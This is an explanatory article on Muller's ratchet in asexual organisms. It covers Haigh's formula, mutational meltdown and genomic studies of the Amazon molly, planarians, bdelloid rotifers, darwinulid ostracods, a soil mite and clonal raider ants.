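### How the ratchet clicks

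In a clone of 1,000 water fleas, about 50 might carry no harmful mutations, 150 might carry one and the rest more. In each generation, some offspring of the mutation-free 50 acquire a mutation and so fall outside the group. But mutation-free animals have slightly more offspring than the others, which makes up for the loss and keeps the group at about 50 on average. The exact number varies by chance, and might be 50 in one generation, 41 in the next and 56 in the third.

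If a run of bad luck brings the number of mutation-free animals to zero, the others can't replace them, because offspring inherit their mother's mutations and may add more. This loss is one click of the ratchet. Animals with one mutation are now the best in the population, and their number settles at about 50, as the mutation-free group's did. In time they may die out too, leaving two mutations as the minimum. At first, different animals may carry different mutations, but one mutation usually spreads to the whole population soon after a click.

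A sexual population can reverse a click, because parents with different faulty genes can have offspring that inherit working copies from each. A clone has to rely on rarer events, such as a new mutation that undoes an earlier one or compensates for it. The basic model doesn't include these events, though *A small noise approximation for Muller's Ratchet* (2026) mentions a variant that does. Etheridge, Pfaffelhuber and Wakolbinger (2007), in *How often does the ratchet click?*, note that the ratchet may also explain why Y chromosomes have degenerated in sexual species, since large parts of them don't recombine.

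### Haigh's formula

John Haigh worked out the mathematics in 1978. He assumed a population of constant size in which every harmful mutation does the same amount of damage. The expected number of individuals in the least-mutated group is then

n₀ = N exp(−U/s)

where N is the size of the population, U is the average number of new harmful mutations in each offspring, and s is the fraction of fitness that each mutation removes. The term exp(−U/s) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power −U/s.

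The formula follows from a balance between mutation and selection. A proportion exp(−U) of offspring acquire no new mutation, so the mutation-free group holds steady only if the population's average fitness is exp(−U) times that of a mutation-free individual. If the number of mutations per individual follows a Poisson distribution (the usual pattern for rare independent events) with mean m, average fitness on the same scale is exp(−sm). The two fitness values are equal when m = U/s, and the proportion of individuals with no mutations is then exp(−U/s). Milder mutations leave a smaller mutation-free group because each individual carries more of them before selection balances their arrival.

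*Quantifying the threat of extinction from Muller's ratchet* (Loewe and Lamatsch, 2008) used an N of 316,000 for a clonal fish. This example uses the same N and assumes that each mutation removes 2% of fitness (s = 0.02).

| New harmful mutations per offspring (U) | Average number carried (U/s) | Expected size of the least-mutated group (n₀) | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.5 | about 26,000 | 0.26 |
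| 0.1 | 5 | about 2,100 | 0.48 |
| 0.2 | 10 | about 14 | 0.90 |
| 0.4 | 20 | less than 0.001 | 1.70 |

The last column is a measure that Etheridge and colleagues found to be the best single guide to the ratchet's speed:

γ = U / (s × ln(NU))

where ln is the natural logarithm. As a rule of thumb, clicks are extremely rare when γ is below one half. Between one half and 1, the average wait between clicks is roughly proportional to n₀, and above 1 the ratchet clicks very often. So at a U of 0.05 the ratchet barely moves, while at 0.4 it runs freely.

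A large clean group lasts so long partly because it tends to recover from losses. When it shrinks, the population's average fitness falls, so the remaining clean individuals have a bigger advantage. But according to *Fluctuations of fitness distributions and the rate of Muller's ratchet* (2012), average fitness responds slowly, which gives the group more time to drift towards zero. In this regime a click needs a rare, large fluctuation, as *Muller's ratchet with overlapping generations* (2013) explains, and the likelihood of such a fluctuation falls exponentially as n₀ × s rises.

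Population size matters much less than the mutation rate, U. A population ten times as large has a least-mutated group ten times as large, but doubling U from 0.2 to 0.4 makes that group about 22,000 times smaller. At a U of 0.4, a population would need about 485 million members before we could expect even one in that group.

### Mutational meltdown

Every click makes the best individuals slightly less fit, but the population may not shrink for a long time, since most animals produce far more young than can survive. Loewe and Lamatsch calculate the number of clicks a species can withstand as

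C = log(1/R) / log(1 − s)

where R is the largest number of offspring that an undamaged female can produce. With an R of 500 and an s of 0.02, C is about 308. After that many clicks, a female who could once have had 500 young can have only about one.

From then on, the population shrinks. A smaller population loses its least-mutated members more quickly, which lowers fitness and makes the population smaller still. This feedback is called mutational meltdown, and Michael Lynch, Wilfried Gabriel and others developed the theory of it in the 1990s. Loewe and Lamatsch leave the meltdown out of their estimates because it is brief compared with the decay before it.

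Medical researchers hope to cause mutational meltdown in viruses with drugs that increase their mutation rate. In *The extinction time under mutational meltdown driven by high mutation rates*, Lansch‐Justen, Cusseddu and colleagues (2022) calculate how long it might take to eliminate a virus this way.

As a population shrinks, fewer beneficial mutations arise, so it adapts more slowly when conditions change. *Extinction vortices are driven more by a shortage of beneficial mutations* calls this "mutational drought" and argues that it contributes more to extinction than the buildup of harmful mutations (meltdown) does.

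Laboratory clones can die out when researchers repeatedly cut their populations to very small numbers. *Mutation accumulation in Tetrahymena* reports that an average of 1.25 clones of this single-celled organism died out at each reduction, compared with 0.01 and 0.06 in experiments on yeast and bacteria. Although these losses look like meltdown, ordinary mutations are unlikely to be the only cause. When *Tetrahymena* divides, it distributes the chromosomes of its main nucleus unevenly, so some cells probably died because they had gained or lost whole chromosomes.

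### The Amazon molly

The Amazon molly, a fish from the rivers of south Texas and north-eastern Mexico, is a good test of the ratchet in nature. All Amazon mollies are female and descend from one cross between two sexual species, *Poecilia mexicana* and *Poecilia latipinna*. A female must mate with a male of a related species because her eggs need sperm to start developing, but the eggs normally discard his DNA. Both parent species survive, so researchers can compare the clone with its closest sexual relatives.

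Loewe and Lamatsch estimated how long the ratchet should take to drive the species extinct, using mathematical approximations and 24,251 simulations run on computers around the world through the evolution@home project. They assumed one generation a year. The table gives their shortest extinction times for different mutation rates.

| New harmful mutations per offspring (U) | Shortest time to extinction | Loss of fitness per mutation that leads to it |
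|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | about 3 million years | 0.1% |
| 0.05 | about 200,000 years | 0.5% |
| 0.1 | about 50,000 years | 0.5–1% |
| 0.5 | about 5,000 years | 0.5–5% |
| 1 | about 300 years | 10% |

Mutations with intermediate effects are the most dangerous. Milder ones build up easily but do little damage, while selection removes the more severe ones before they can spread. With a deleterious mutation rate (U) of 0.5 and a selection coefficient (s) of 0.02, extinction in 5,000 years means roughly one click of the ratchet every 16 years.

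Loewe and Lamatsch's best estimate of U was 0.4, a rate that would have driven the species extinct within a few thousand years. Yet they estimated that it was 40,000 to 100,000 years old, and later work suggests at least 100,000. A larger population would not explain the discrepancy, because at high mutation rates even a population of 10 million fish would have gone extinct.

The Amazon molly also showed little sign of decay. Wild-caught females carried an average of 28 embryos, not significantly different from *P. mexicana*. The fish had about as many parasites as its sexual relatives, although the Red Queen hypothesis predicts that a clone should have more. Another search found no signs of coevolution with parasites.

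Loewe and Lamatsch considered several ways the species might have survived. Repeated crosses between the parent species could have supplied fresh clones, but mitochondrial DNA pointed to a single origin, and many attempts to breed a fertile asexual hybrid in the laboratory had failed. A small piece of the father's DNA, about 1% of a genome, occasionally survives in the egg as an extra chromosome, which might bring in undamaged genes. Helpful mutations might also make up for the harmful ones if they are common enough. Loewe and Lamatsch also considered recombination between the fish's own two sets of chromosomes, but doubted it would be enough.

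### Repair by gene conversion

In *Gene conversion empowers natural selection in a clonal fish species*, Ricemeyer, Schaefer and colleagues (2026) looked for decay directly by sequencing the genomes of the Amazon molly and both parent species. They separated the two sets of chromosomes the molly inherited, to compare each set with the species it came from, and reconstructed the ancestral genomes to see which changes had happened since.

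Both sets had changed faster in the clone. The set from *P. latipinna* had accumulated 1.31 changes per thousand DNA letters, compared with 0.87 in the sexual species. The difference was smaller for *P. mexicana*, at 2.37 compared with 2.21.

A genome can change faster without accumulating more harmful mutations. Some mutations in a gene alter the protein it encodes, while others are silent. Selection has little effect on silent mutations, so if it has become worse at removing harmful ones, the ratio of protein-altering to silent changes should rise. Ricemeyer and colleagues found a negligible difference in this ratio between the clone and its sexual relatives.

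They attribute this largely to gene conversion. When a chromosome breaks, the cell can repair it by copying the matching stretch from the other chromosome in the pair, which overwrites the original sequence. Suppose a fish has one sound and one damaged copy of a gene. Without conversion, all her daughters inherit both. If conversion in an egg replaces the damaged copy with the sound one, the daughter from that egg has two sound copies and passes them on, which reverses a step of the ratchet. If the copying goes the other way, the daughter has two damaged copies and is likely to be less fit than her sisters, so selection can eliminate her descendants. Conversion can therefore help even if its direction is random, because it creates differences in fitness that selection can act on.

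Gene conversion had overwritten an average of 6.26% of the genome in each of 19 Amazon mollies. Together, the overwritten stretches from all 19 fish covered about a fifth of the genome. Chromosomes regularly swap long sections in sexual species, but the researchers found only one such swap in the fish whose genome they assembled in full.

The researchers also identified 195,406 places where conversion had acted on a mutation that arose after the 19 fish last shared an ancestor. Conversion had restored the original version 10.6 times as often as it had spread the new one. This ratio might partly reflect a bias in how cells repair DNA. The better evidence for selection is that conversion eliminated mutations more often when they were likely to be more harmful. Compared with mutations of little expected effect, the odds of elimination were about 2.2 times as high for those that severely disrupted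 a protein and 1.4 times as high for those that made a smaller change.

Conversion may also have helped the fish adapt. Outside genes, it was more common where the retained version showed signs of having been useful in its parent species. Many of these stretches lie near genes that help cells stick together and communicate. Ricemeyer and colleagues suggest that the two parental versions of these regions worked badly together in the hybrid, and that conversion allowed selection to favour one of them.

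Gene conversion does only part of what sex does. It can't repair a gene once both copies are damaged, and it can't bring together helpful mutations that arose in different fish. In LMU's *How a clonal fish avoids genetic decay* (2026), a university news article about the study, one of the study's senior authors credits the fish with "the genetic health that normally comes from sexual reproduction", which is too generous as a general description.

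Conversion can also do harm, because some variants have little effect as long as the other copy of the gene works, but do damage when both copies are the same. Amini and Bracht (2025), in *Gain and Loss of Heterozygosity in the Genome of the Asexual Nematode*, describe this risk in a worm found 1.3 kilometres down a South African gold mine. The worm's two sets of chromosomes have become identical across about 7% of its genome. One identical stretch is over a million letters long, far more than the 200 to 1,000 typical of gene conversion, so they think a rare exchange between chromosomes in a recent ancestor most likely caused it.

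Conversion may also not be enough to explain the Amazon molly's survival. Loewe and Lamatsch had estimated the maximum effect of recombination within a single fish by assuming that her two sets of chromosomes recombine freely in every generation. In their model, this roughly halves U, because half of the new mutations disappear, and doubles s, because the rest end up in both copies. If U was 0.4 and s was 0.02, U/s falls from 20 to 5, and the expected size of the clean group rises from less than one fish to about 2,100. But for mutations a quarter as harmful, U/s is still 20 with free recombination, so they keep accumulating. Loewe and Lamatsch still predicted extinction within the species' estimated age of 81,000 years. Either something else is also helping the fish, or the rate of harmful mutation is lower than they thought.

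### A flatworm that reproduces by splitting

Planarians are flatworms that can regrow a whole body from a piece. Some populations of the planarian *Schmidtea mediterranea* never develop sexual organs and reproduce only by splitting in two, while others reproduce only by sex. *Stepwise emergence of recombination suppression precedes fissiparous asexuality* (Brand, Patil and colleagues, 2026) presents the genome sequence of an asexual laboratory strain descended from one worm collected from a fountain in Barcelona in 1998. It also compares 20 wild asexual worms from Menorca with 29 wild sexual worms from Sardinia.

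The asexual worms had higher ratios of protein-altering to silent changes, as the ratchet predicts, but only by a tiny amount. The laboratory strains were so similar that only 89 genes differed enough for a reliable comparison, and the effect in those was small. Across 12,470 genes in the wild worms, the difference was also very small. Occasional sex doesn't seem to explain the result, because it would have broken up combinations of variants that lie far apart on a chromosome, and in Menorca those combinations were intact.

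The asexual worms may have avoided much decay partly because they lost sex recently. An earlier estimate, based on a short piece of one gene and the break-up of an ancient continent, put their split from the sexual worms at 8.4 million years ago. Brand and colleagues used the whole genome and a mutation rate measured in worms of known parentage, and estimated that the split happened about 400,000 years ago. A second method gave 170,000 years. These dates depend heavily on the mutation rate, and allowing for wide uncertainty in it gives a range of 10,000 to 3.4 million years.

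Brand and colleagues argue that the worms should have more damage than they do, even if the younger age is right. They suggest that the way the worms reproduce may limit the damage. An animal that grows from an egg starts as a single cell, so a mutation in that cell ends up throughout its body. A planarian that grows from a piece of its parent starts with many stem cells, and if those with harmful mutations divide more slowly, healthier ones can replace them. Nobody has yet tested whether this happens often enough to matter. Brand and colleagues also leave open the possibility that asexual planarians are evolutionary dead ends, which spread quickly at first and later die out from accumulated damage.

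Chromosome rearrangements may explain how the worms lost sex. Large sections had flipped or moved in a sexual ancestor, and a rearranged chromosome recombines poorly with an unrearranged partner. One flip suppressed recombination across about 35% of the genome, a second raised this to about 60%, and an exchange between two chromosomes extended it to nearly all the rest. If this reconstruction is correct, sex already gave the worms few of its usual benefits by the time they lost it.

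### Do asexual lineages die young?

Muller's ratchet seems to run at very different speeds in different lineages, and the Amazon molly and the planarian do not show that it is harmless in general. Brand and colleagues cite numerous studies that found more harmful mutations in parthenogenetic animals than in their sexual relatives. But in some old asexual lineages, other researchers found that selection was removing harmful mutations as effectively as in sexual relatives, or more so.

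Most asexual lineages are single twigs on the tree of life, each next to a sexual species, and few form large groups of their own. Biologists have long inferred from this pattern that asexual lineages are short-lived, because it is what we would expect if they often arose but soon went extinct. *Loss of males from mixed-sex societies in termites* describes a typical case, a termite whose all-female populations have a single origin. Every other known termite is sexual.

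Plant-feeding mites of the genus *Bryobia* are one exception. *Origins of asexuality in Bryobia mites* reports males in only 7 of 111 populations. The two sexual species were small branches within asexual groups on the evolutionary tree, so either asexuality arose several times or some of these mites regained sex.

More importantly, asexual lineages can appear as scattered twigs on the evolutionary tree even if they don't go extinct any faster than sexual ones. Suppose a group of animals doubles its number of species every 10 million years, no species dies out, and each species has the same small chance per million years of losing sex for good. Because there were fewer species in the past, about half of all asexual lineages will have arisen in the last 10 million years, and three-quarters in the last 20 million. Most will be single species or small clusters with close sexual relatives, as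 in nature.

*Multiple independent origins of auto-pollination in tropical orchids* makes a similar point about self-fertilisation in plants, which biologists have also often called a dead end. It cites work on primroses in which the best-fitting model explained the scattered self-fertilising species by frequent switches to self-fertilisation and rare switches back, without any extinction. Self-fertilisation isn't cloning, but the evolutionary trees are hard to interpret for the same reason.

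*Lineage Selection and the Maintenance of Sex* observes that biologists widely accept that clonal lineages go extinct at a higher rate, but have tested this "surprisingly little". In one attempt, Neiman and colleagues found that the published ages of asexual lineages formed a fairly smooth series, with no gap between the oldest lineages and the rest. They inferred that similar processes limit the lifespan of clones in many kinds of organism. *Do clones degenerate over time?* disputes this inference because Neiman's team judged the smoothness by eye. The paper added an imaginary asexual lineage 1.2 billion years old, perhaps as old as sex, and the series still looked smooth. Several statistical distributions also fitted the real ages about equally well.

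The ages of asexual lineages are uncertain. Researchers usually date the split between an asexual lineage and its nearest living sexual relative, but the lineage may have lost sex much later. The asexual termites split from the sexual ones about 14 million years ago, but asexual termites from six sites had identical sequences in the two pieces of DNA studied, so they may have spread much more recently. The new age estimates for the planarian are at most a twentieth of the old one.

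Clear evidence of a higher extinction rate would settle whether asexual lineages die young, but not whether the ratchet is responsible, since parasites or a shortage of helpful mutations could also eliminate clones. The most useful evidence would come from the oldest groups. In the example where no species goes extinct, about one asexual lineage in sixteen would be more than 40 million years old, and each of these would have grown into a group of 16 or more species on average. If asexual lineages die out faster than sexual ones, such groups should be rarer than that. Much therefore depends on whether a few candidates, such as the microscopic bdelloid rotifers, have really gone without sex for as long as biologists have thought.

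## Animals thought to have lived without sex for millions of years

Bdelloid rotifers are animals less than half a millimetre long. They live in fresh water and in the film of water on mosses and lichens, where a coin-sized patch may hold hundreds. Biologists have named more than 460 species, and the group is at least 50 million years old. No one has ever confirmed seeing a male. Wilson, Pieszko and colleagues (2024), in *Recombination in bdelloid rotifer genomes*, recall that in 1886 the naturalists Hudson and Gosse thought it a "strange fact" that nobody had seen one in a century and a half of observation.

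In 1986 John Maynard Smith, who had set out the twofold cost of sex, called the bdelloids an evolutionary scandal because they seemed to contradict the expectation that asexual lineages soon go extinct. The bdelloids have split into hundreds of species and spread as far as Antarctica and the Atacama Desert. If they really have no sex, animal lineages can survive without it for millions of years.

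### How biologists test for ancient asexuality

The simplest evidence that bdelloids live without sex is that no one has confirmed a male among the hundreds of thousands examined. If males appeared at random, finding none among 300,000 animals would make a rate above about one in 100,000 unlikely. Males could still be rarer, or appear only in certain conditions. However, monogonont rotifers, a related group, produce males only some of the time, and biologists have described those males in detail over the same centuries and in overlapping habitats. The only possible sighting of bdelloid males, in 1923, came from a sample that also contained monogononts, and the observer neither isolated nor drew the two animals.

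A more direct test looks for a pattern called the Meselson effect, after the geneticist Matthew Meselson. Mating keeps redistributing gene copies among the members of a sexual species. In a clone without recombination, the two chromosomes of each pair descend side by side and collect separate mutations. The proportion of DNA letters at which they differ should therefore grow as

D = 2μt

where μ is the number of new mutations per letter per year, and t is the number of years since the lineage lost sex. The 2 is there because both copies change. If μ were one in a billion, the copies would differ at about a tenth of their letters after 50 million years. A family tree of the gene copies would also look odd. The first copy in one animal would be more closely related to the first copy in an animal from a distant population than to the second copy in its own body.

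Gene conversion can erase this pattern by making the two copies alike. If it removes each difference with a probability of c per year, D stops growing at about 2μ/c. With the same μ and a c of one in a million, the copies would never differ at more than about 0.2% of their letters, however old the clone. A small difference therefore doesn't prove that a lineage has had sex. A large difference may not mean the clone is old, because a clone that began as a cross between two species, like the Amazon molly, started with two different sets of chromosomes.

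Allele sharing would be evidence of genetic exchange. For example, one of animal A's two copies of a gene might nearly match a copy in animal B, while A's other copy nearly matches one in animal C. Clonal relatives that separated recently should match at both copies, so a match at only one suggests that copies have moved between lines of descent.

### Reversals in the bdelloid evidence

As late as 2011, *The existence of species rests on a metastable equilibrium* claimed that there was "absolutely no doubt" that bdelloids reproduce strictly asexually. Most of the genetic evidence for this has since collapsed, and so has some of the evidence against it. Wilson and colleagues describe these reversals:

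| Early finding | What it seemed to show | What researchers found later |
|---|---|---|
| Two very different versions of each gene | The Meselson effect | An ancient duplication or hybridisation had produced the two versions, and each exists as a pair of similar copies |
| Certain kinds of transposon missing | Long-term asexuality | Later surveys found them |
| Chromosomes too rearranged to pair up | Long-term asexuality | The rearrangements were errors in assembling the genome, which has six matching pairs |
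| Three lineages that shared gene copies symmetrically | Recent sex | Only two of the lineages were closely related, and the first study had by chance sampled four of the few places where the third matched |
| Genes that had moved between individuals and species | Genetic exchange without mating | Contamination between samples could explain them |

(A transposon is a stretch of DNA that can move or copy itself to new places in the genome.)

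Biologists have also changed their account of how bdelloids make eggs. In 2018 *Evolutionary diversity and novelty of DNA repair genes in asexual Bdelloid rotifers* still described egg production as simple cell division in which chromosomes never pair. Microscope studies of one species, *Adineta vaga*, have since shown that matching chromosomes pair in the developing egg, which gives them a chance to swap DNA. They do not then separate as they would in a sexual animal, so the egg keeps both sets and develops without sperm.

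Newer studies have again reported genetic exchange between individuals. *The ancient asexual that isn't*, a blog post by researchers about their own study, describes sequencing 11 *A. vaga* from moss collected in two regions of Russia. The researchers looked for places in the genome with three variants where some animals carried the first and second, some the first and third, and others the second and third. They found such places much more often than they expected from repeated mutation. Three of the animals also looked like hybrids, which suggested mating. In another species, *Macrotrachela quadricornifera*, two animals shared one identical copy in 315 of 622 regions surveyed but differed more in the rest, and the researchers who compared them inferred very recent sex.

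Gene conversion within one animal can't explain the three pairings, because it only makes the animal's two copies alike. But if it has overwritten part of a stretch of DNA, that stretch contains two histories, and a family tree drawn from all of it may falsely suggest sharing. Wilson and colleagues point out that both studies analysed shared copies using less than a tenth of the genome, so errors in assembling, filtering or sorting the DNA could have influenced the results. They want further validation before accepting either report.

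The review finds no positive genomic evidence that bdelloids are ancient asexuals, and no clear evidence of sex either. Bdelloids might mate with males that nobody has recognised, exchange DNA without mating, or do neither. Wilson and colleagues recommend simulating each possibility and comparing the results with whole genomes, without placing the burden of proof on either side. The best evidence that bdelloids don't mate is still that nobody has found a male, but this is stronger evidence against frequent sex than against sex once in thousands of generations.

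### Recombination and repair within one line of descent

Houtain, Llirós Dupré and colleagues (2026), in *Transgenerational chromosome repair in the asexual bdelloid rotifer Adineta vaga*, tested how much a bdelloid genome changes when no other animal can contribute DNA. They bred 22 lines from one laboratory strain, starting each generation from a single hatchling. Eleven lines stayed wet for about 117 to 134 generations. The other eleven went through four ten-day dry periods and reached about 75 to 87 generations. The researchers compared each line's genome with its ancestor's.

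On average, the two chromosome copies had become identical at 4.23% of the places where they originally differed. Some of the affected stretches were short, which fits gene conversion. Others were more than a million letters long and often reached the end of a chromosome, which fits a large exchange between the paired chromosomes. These changes also occurred in the lines that never dried out, so recombination is a normal part of making eggs in this species. Drying seemed to speed up recombination, although the dried lines had also gone through some uncounted generations.

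In the wet lines, each difference between the two copies had a probability of about 0.000324 of disappearing per generation. At that rate, half of all differences would be gone after some 2,100 generations, a very short time in the history of the bdelloids. New mutations would replace them far too slowly if bdelloids mutate at roughly the usual rate for animals. Wild *A. vaga* still seem to keep many differences. Houtain and colleagues suggest that natural selection eliminates animals that have lost too many. Selection could hardly do this in the experiment, because every generation started from one hatchling. Genetic exchange between wild animals could also restore differences, and the experiment can't rule that out.

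To study repair, the researchers also exposed *A. vaga* to radiation that should have broken each genome in about 440 places, then bred clones from eggs that had not yet developed at the time. One clone was missing large pieces from one member of several chromosome pairs. After six more months of breeding, much of the missing DNA had returned, filling in from the edges of each gap, and the two smallest gaps had closed. Gaps in both members of a pair did not recover, because no intact copy remained to supply the sequence.

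In an automated count, the clone's eggs also averaged 14.7 separate pieces of DNA, compared with 9.7 in normal eggs. Houtain and colleagues infer that mothers pass on broken chromosomes, and that each generation extends the broken ends by copying from the intact matching chromosome. They measured mixed populations rather than following individual chromosomes, and their simulations could also match the data if a few animals repaired a gap completely in one step. They favour gradual repair because larger gaps recovered more slowly.

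Such repair keeps an animal's descendants alive after severe damage, but Wilson and colleagues consider it an open question whether it also stops ordinary harmful mutations from building up. They cite older studies in which bdelloids accumulated harmful changes as fast as monogononts, or slightly faster.

### Drying out, blowing away and borrowing genes

More than 95% of bdelloid species live in places that sometimes dry out, according to *Back to the roots, desiccation and radiation resistances are ancestral characters*. When this happens, the animals lose almost all their water, contract into flat ovals and show no signs of metabolism. This dormancy usually lasts days or weeks, and occasionally several years, according to *Comparative genomics of bdelloid rotifers*. Antonie van Leeuwenhoek saw them recover three centuries ago, when he added water to dry dirt from a gutter and animals began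 swimming within half an hour.

Dormancy can also get rid of parasites. Wilson and Sherman (2010), in *Anciently Asexual Bdelloid Rotifers Escape Lethal Fungal Parasites by Drying Up and Blowing Away*, infected laboratory populations of a bdelloid with a deadly fungus and dried them out. Some populations recovered without the fungus, more often after longer dry periods. Dried rotifers carried by wind could also start new populations free of it.

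Even without producing new genotypes, a bdelloid clone could therefore escape a parasite that has adapted to it. Cloning even helps, because one female can start a population by herself. If a tenth of the rotifers drifting on the wind carry the fungus, a lone founder has a 90% chance of starting an uninfected population, but a group of ten has about a 35% chance. The escape depends on the parasite being worse than its host at surviving drought or travelling, so one successful experiment with a fungus doesn't show that bdelloids can escape all their enemies this way. This kind of escape also can't protect the few species that live in permanent water and have lost the ability to survive drying.

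Bdelloids may have a further defence in genes from other kingdoms of life. Horizontal gene transfer, the movement of DNA between organisms other than from parent to offspring, is common in bacteria but much rarer in animals. More than 8% of bdelloid genes appear to have come from bacteria, fungi, plants and other non-animals. These genes are in the bdelloids' own chromosomes, so contamination can't explain them.

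Some of the acquired genes probably help bdelloids resist fungi. When researchers exposed the animals to pathogens, a disproportionate number of the genes that became more active were acquired ones. *Cultivation of Bdelloid Rotifer Adineta vaga with Synthetic Medium* attributes antifungal defences to horizontal transfer, but the evidence is still indirect. Researchers have lacked a way to switch off particular genes in bdelloids, so they haven't been able to test what most of the acquired genes do.

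Horizontal transfer is also too slow to replace sex. Wilson and colleagues cite an estimate of 12.8 genes gained per million years, or about one every 78,000 years. A parasite could adapt to a common clone many times over before the next gene arrived. The acquired genes could still provide lasting defences that other animals lack.

One early theory linked the foreign genes to drying, because an animal repairing broken chromosomes might accidentally include DNA from its surroundings. *DNA and RNA Damage, Protection, and Repair in Desiccation-Tolerant Metazoans* urges caution here. Bdelloids that can't survive drying have also gained foreign genes, while tardigrades, which can survive it, have far fewer.

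### Darwinulid ostracods

Ostracods are small crustaceans enclosed in two hinged shells. In one family, the darwinulids, male and female shells differ in shape because mothers carry their young inside. The shells fossilise well, so researchers can look for males among fossils. Fossils suggest that the family has had no males for at least 200 million years, according to Tran Van, Anselmetti and colleagues (2021), in *First annotated draft genomes of nonmarine ostracods*. The best-studied species, *Darwinula stevensoni*, is estimated to have had no males for 20 to 25 million years.

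One study reported a few males in a single living species. Nobody has shown that they can mate successfully or pass on genes, and they may be remnants of development that no longer have a function. Fossils can't settle the matter, because a collection of several thousand shells could easily contain no males if only one animal in ten thousand were male.

Genetic data do not show the Meselson effect either. The two gene copies in *D. stevensoni* differ at 0.92 to 0.99% of their letters, compared with 1.32 to 1.43% in a sexual ostracod from another family. Earlier work suggested that gene conversion is common in *D. stevensoni*, which could explain the small difference even if the species has had no sex for 20 million years. The case for ancient asexuality in darwinulids therefore still depends mainly on the absence of males.

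Transposons might provide another clue. Mating helps them spread between lineages, but sex also helps selection eliminate them when they do harm. An asexual lineage should therefore either control its transposons or accumulate them until it goes extinct. Schön, Rodriguez and colleagues found in *A Survey of Transposon Landscapes in the Putative Ancient Asexual Ostracod* (2021) that known transposons made up 19% of the DNA they sampled from *D. stevensoni* and 26% of a draft genome. Many copies were nearly identical, so they had probably been active recently.

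Schön and colleagues think this ostracod may be poor at purging transposons. But transposons make up between 6 and 58% of insect genomes, so the ostracod's share is not unusual for an arthropod, and it is hard to attribute this share to asexuality without figures for sexual ostracods. Very few of the transposons lay in the parts of genes that code for proteins, which may limit the harm. Bdelloids have fewer transposons, so the number of transposons doesn't reliably identify an old asexual lineage.

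Only about 30 darwinulid species have names, far fewer than among the bdelloids. In *Cryptic Species in Putative Ancient Asexual Darwinulids* (Schön, Pinto and colleagues, 2012), differences in a mitochondrial gene divided *D. stevensoni* into five or six species and another darwinulid into seven, mostly by continent. A stretch of nuclear DNA showed fewer divisions, and none within *D. stevensoni*. The family is probably more varied than the number of named species suggests, but the species count depends on which DNA researchers use.

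### The Meselson effect in a soil mite

The best genetic evidence for long-term asexuality in an animal comes from *Oppiella nova*, a mite that lives in soil and leaf litter. In *Haplotype divergence supports long-term asexuality in the oribatid mite Oppiella nova* (2021), Brandt, Tran Van and colleagues compared nine of these mites from three German forests with nine mites of a sexual relative from the same places. They studied the mites' RNA, the working copies that cells make of active genes.

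In seven of the nine *O. nova*, the two gene copies differed more than in almost all the sexual mites. The researchers then drew family trees for stretches of DNA in these seven animals. In 69 of 223 stretches, the tree fitted the Meselson effect significantly better than sexual descent. These stretches covered about 23% of the gene sequence the researchers could analyse. The sexual relative showed no such pattern.

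As the asexual mites spread and separated, the family tree of the first gene copies often branched in the same way as the tree of the second copies. In one lineage, 38 of 55 suitable trees had these matching branches, more than twice as many as expected by chance. The two copies must therefore have been passed down together as the mites separated. A cross between two related species might have produced the first asexual mite and given it very different gene copies from the start, but it wouldn't explain the matching branches.

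Brandt and colleagues call their evidence for long-term asexuality conclusive, but it doesn't show how long the mites have lived without sex. An earlier study used mitochondrial DNA to estimate that lineages within the species separated 6 to 16 million years ago. Brandt and colleagues could not check those dates, because nobody had measured mutation rates in mites and gene conversion has probably erased many of the differences. In the other two mites, the gene copies were too similar to show the effect.

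They also can't rule out some unusual form of sex that affected other parts of the genome. Regular mating is hard to reconcile with their results, because it would have mixed copies on every chromosome. *O. nova* has rare males, but according to *High Levels of Mitotic Gene Conversion Are Needed*, they appear to be sterile.

### A hidden mating in clonal raider ants

Colonies of the clonal raider ant consist entirely of workers, which lay unfertilised eggs that develop into nearly identical females. The species has no known queens, and its workers lack the organ in which other female ants store sperm. A few males hatch by accident. The preprint *Rare sex punctuates strict asexual reproduction in the clonal raider ant* (Lacy, Châline and Kronauer, 2026) comes from a research group that had kept large numbers of these ants for over 17 years without seeing any sign of sex.

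Lacy and colleagues sequenced one ant from a line called T4, which came from a single colony collected in Taiwan in 2001. Two other lines, A and B, also lived there. The ant's mitochondrial DNA, which comes only from the mother, differed from line A's at one place and from line B's at 271. Its other chromosomes were a mixture, with 42% of the gene variants otherwise unique to line A and 49% of those unique to line B, close to the half expected from each parent. The founder of T4 therefore almost certainly had a mother from line A and a father from line B.

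The single mitochondrial difference gives a rough date for the mating. Using the mutation rate of fruit flies and assuming six ant generations a year, Lacy and colleagues expect one new mutation every 70 to 370 years. The mating could have happened as early as the 1620s or as late as the 1990s. This conclusion rests on one ant from T4, and the samples of lines A and B came from Okinawa and the Caribbean island of St Croix. Nobody has found a female capable of mating, so how the mating happened is still unknown.

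Even a rare mating can help undo Muller's ratchet. Suppose two clones each carry 20 harmful mutations that the other lacks, and each daughter has an independent 50% chance of inheriting each mutation. The average daughter also carries 20, but about one in fifty carries 13 or fewer. If there are enough daughters, selection can favour those with the fewest. If a mating leaves only one daughter, she is as likely to carry more mutations than her parents as she is to carry fewer.

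Researchers have found signs of rare sex in other supposedly asexual animals, including brine shrimp and stick insects. In 2012, Schön, Pinto and colleagues had listed certain stick insects as one of four possible groups of ancient asexual animals, along with bdelloids, darwinulids and some oribatid mites. The ants are a reason for caution about the other three groups, because a species can appear completely asexual for decades and still mate once every few centuries.

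### What the survivors share

None of these animals seems to keep its two copies of each chromosome separate from generation to generation. Bdelloids and raider ants exchange DNA between paired chromosomes, although the ants usually keep the differences between their copies. In the mites and ostracods, gene conversion or a similar process has probably made the copies more alike. This may help selection remove harmful mutations, as it seems to in the much younger Amazon molly.

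The old groups also contain many separate lineages. Bdelloids and darwinulids have split into many species, and even the nine mites from three German forests belonged to several lineages. Their survival is therefore poor evidence that a single widespread genotype could last for millions of years.

Large populations may help as well. Brandt and colleagues suggest this as one reason asexual oribatid mites have accumulated fewer slightly harmful mutations than their sexual relatives. Drying out and acquiring foreign genes may be important to bdelloids, but there is no evidence that either explains why the mites or ostracods have survived.

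Unless the dates for all of them are badly wrong, the survivors refute the claim that animals need regular sex to last for millions of years. Losing sex may still usually shorten a lineage's life, since a tendency can have exceptions. It is also uncertain how exceptional the survivors are. The darwinulids have the best fossil record, but their genes provide no positive proof of asexuality. The genes of *O. nova* do provide that proof, but its age is uncertain. Bdelloids are old and varied, but they may have occasionally exchanged genes throughout their history.

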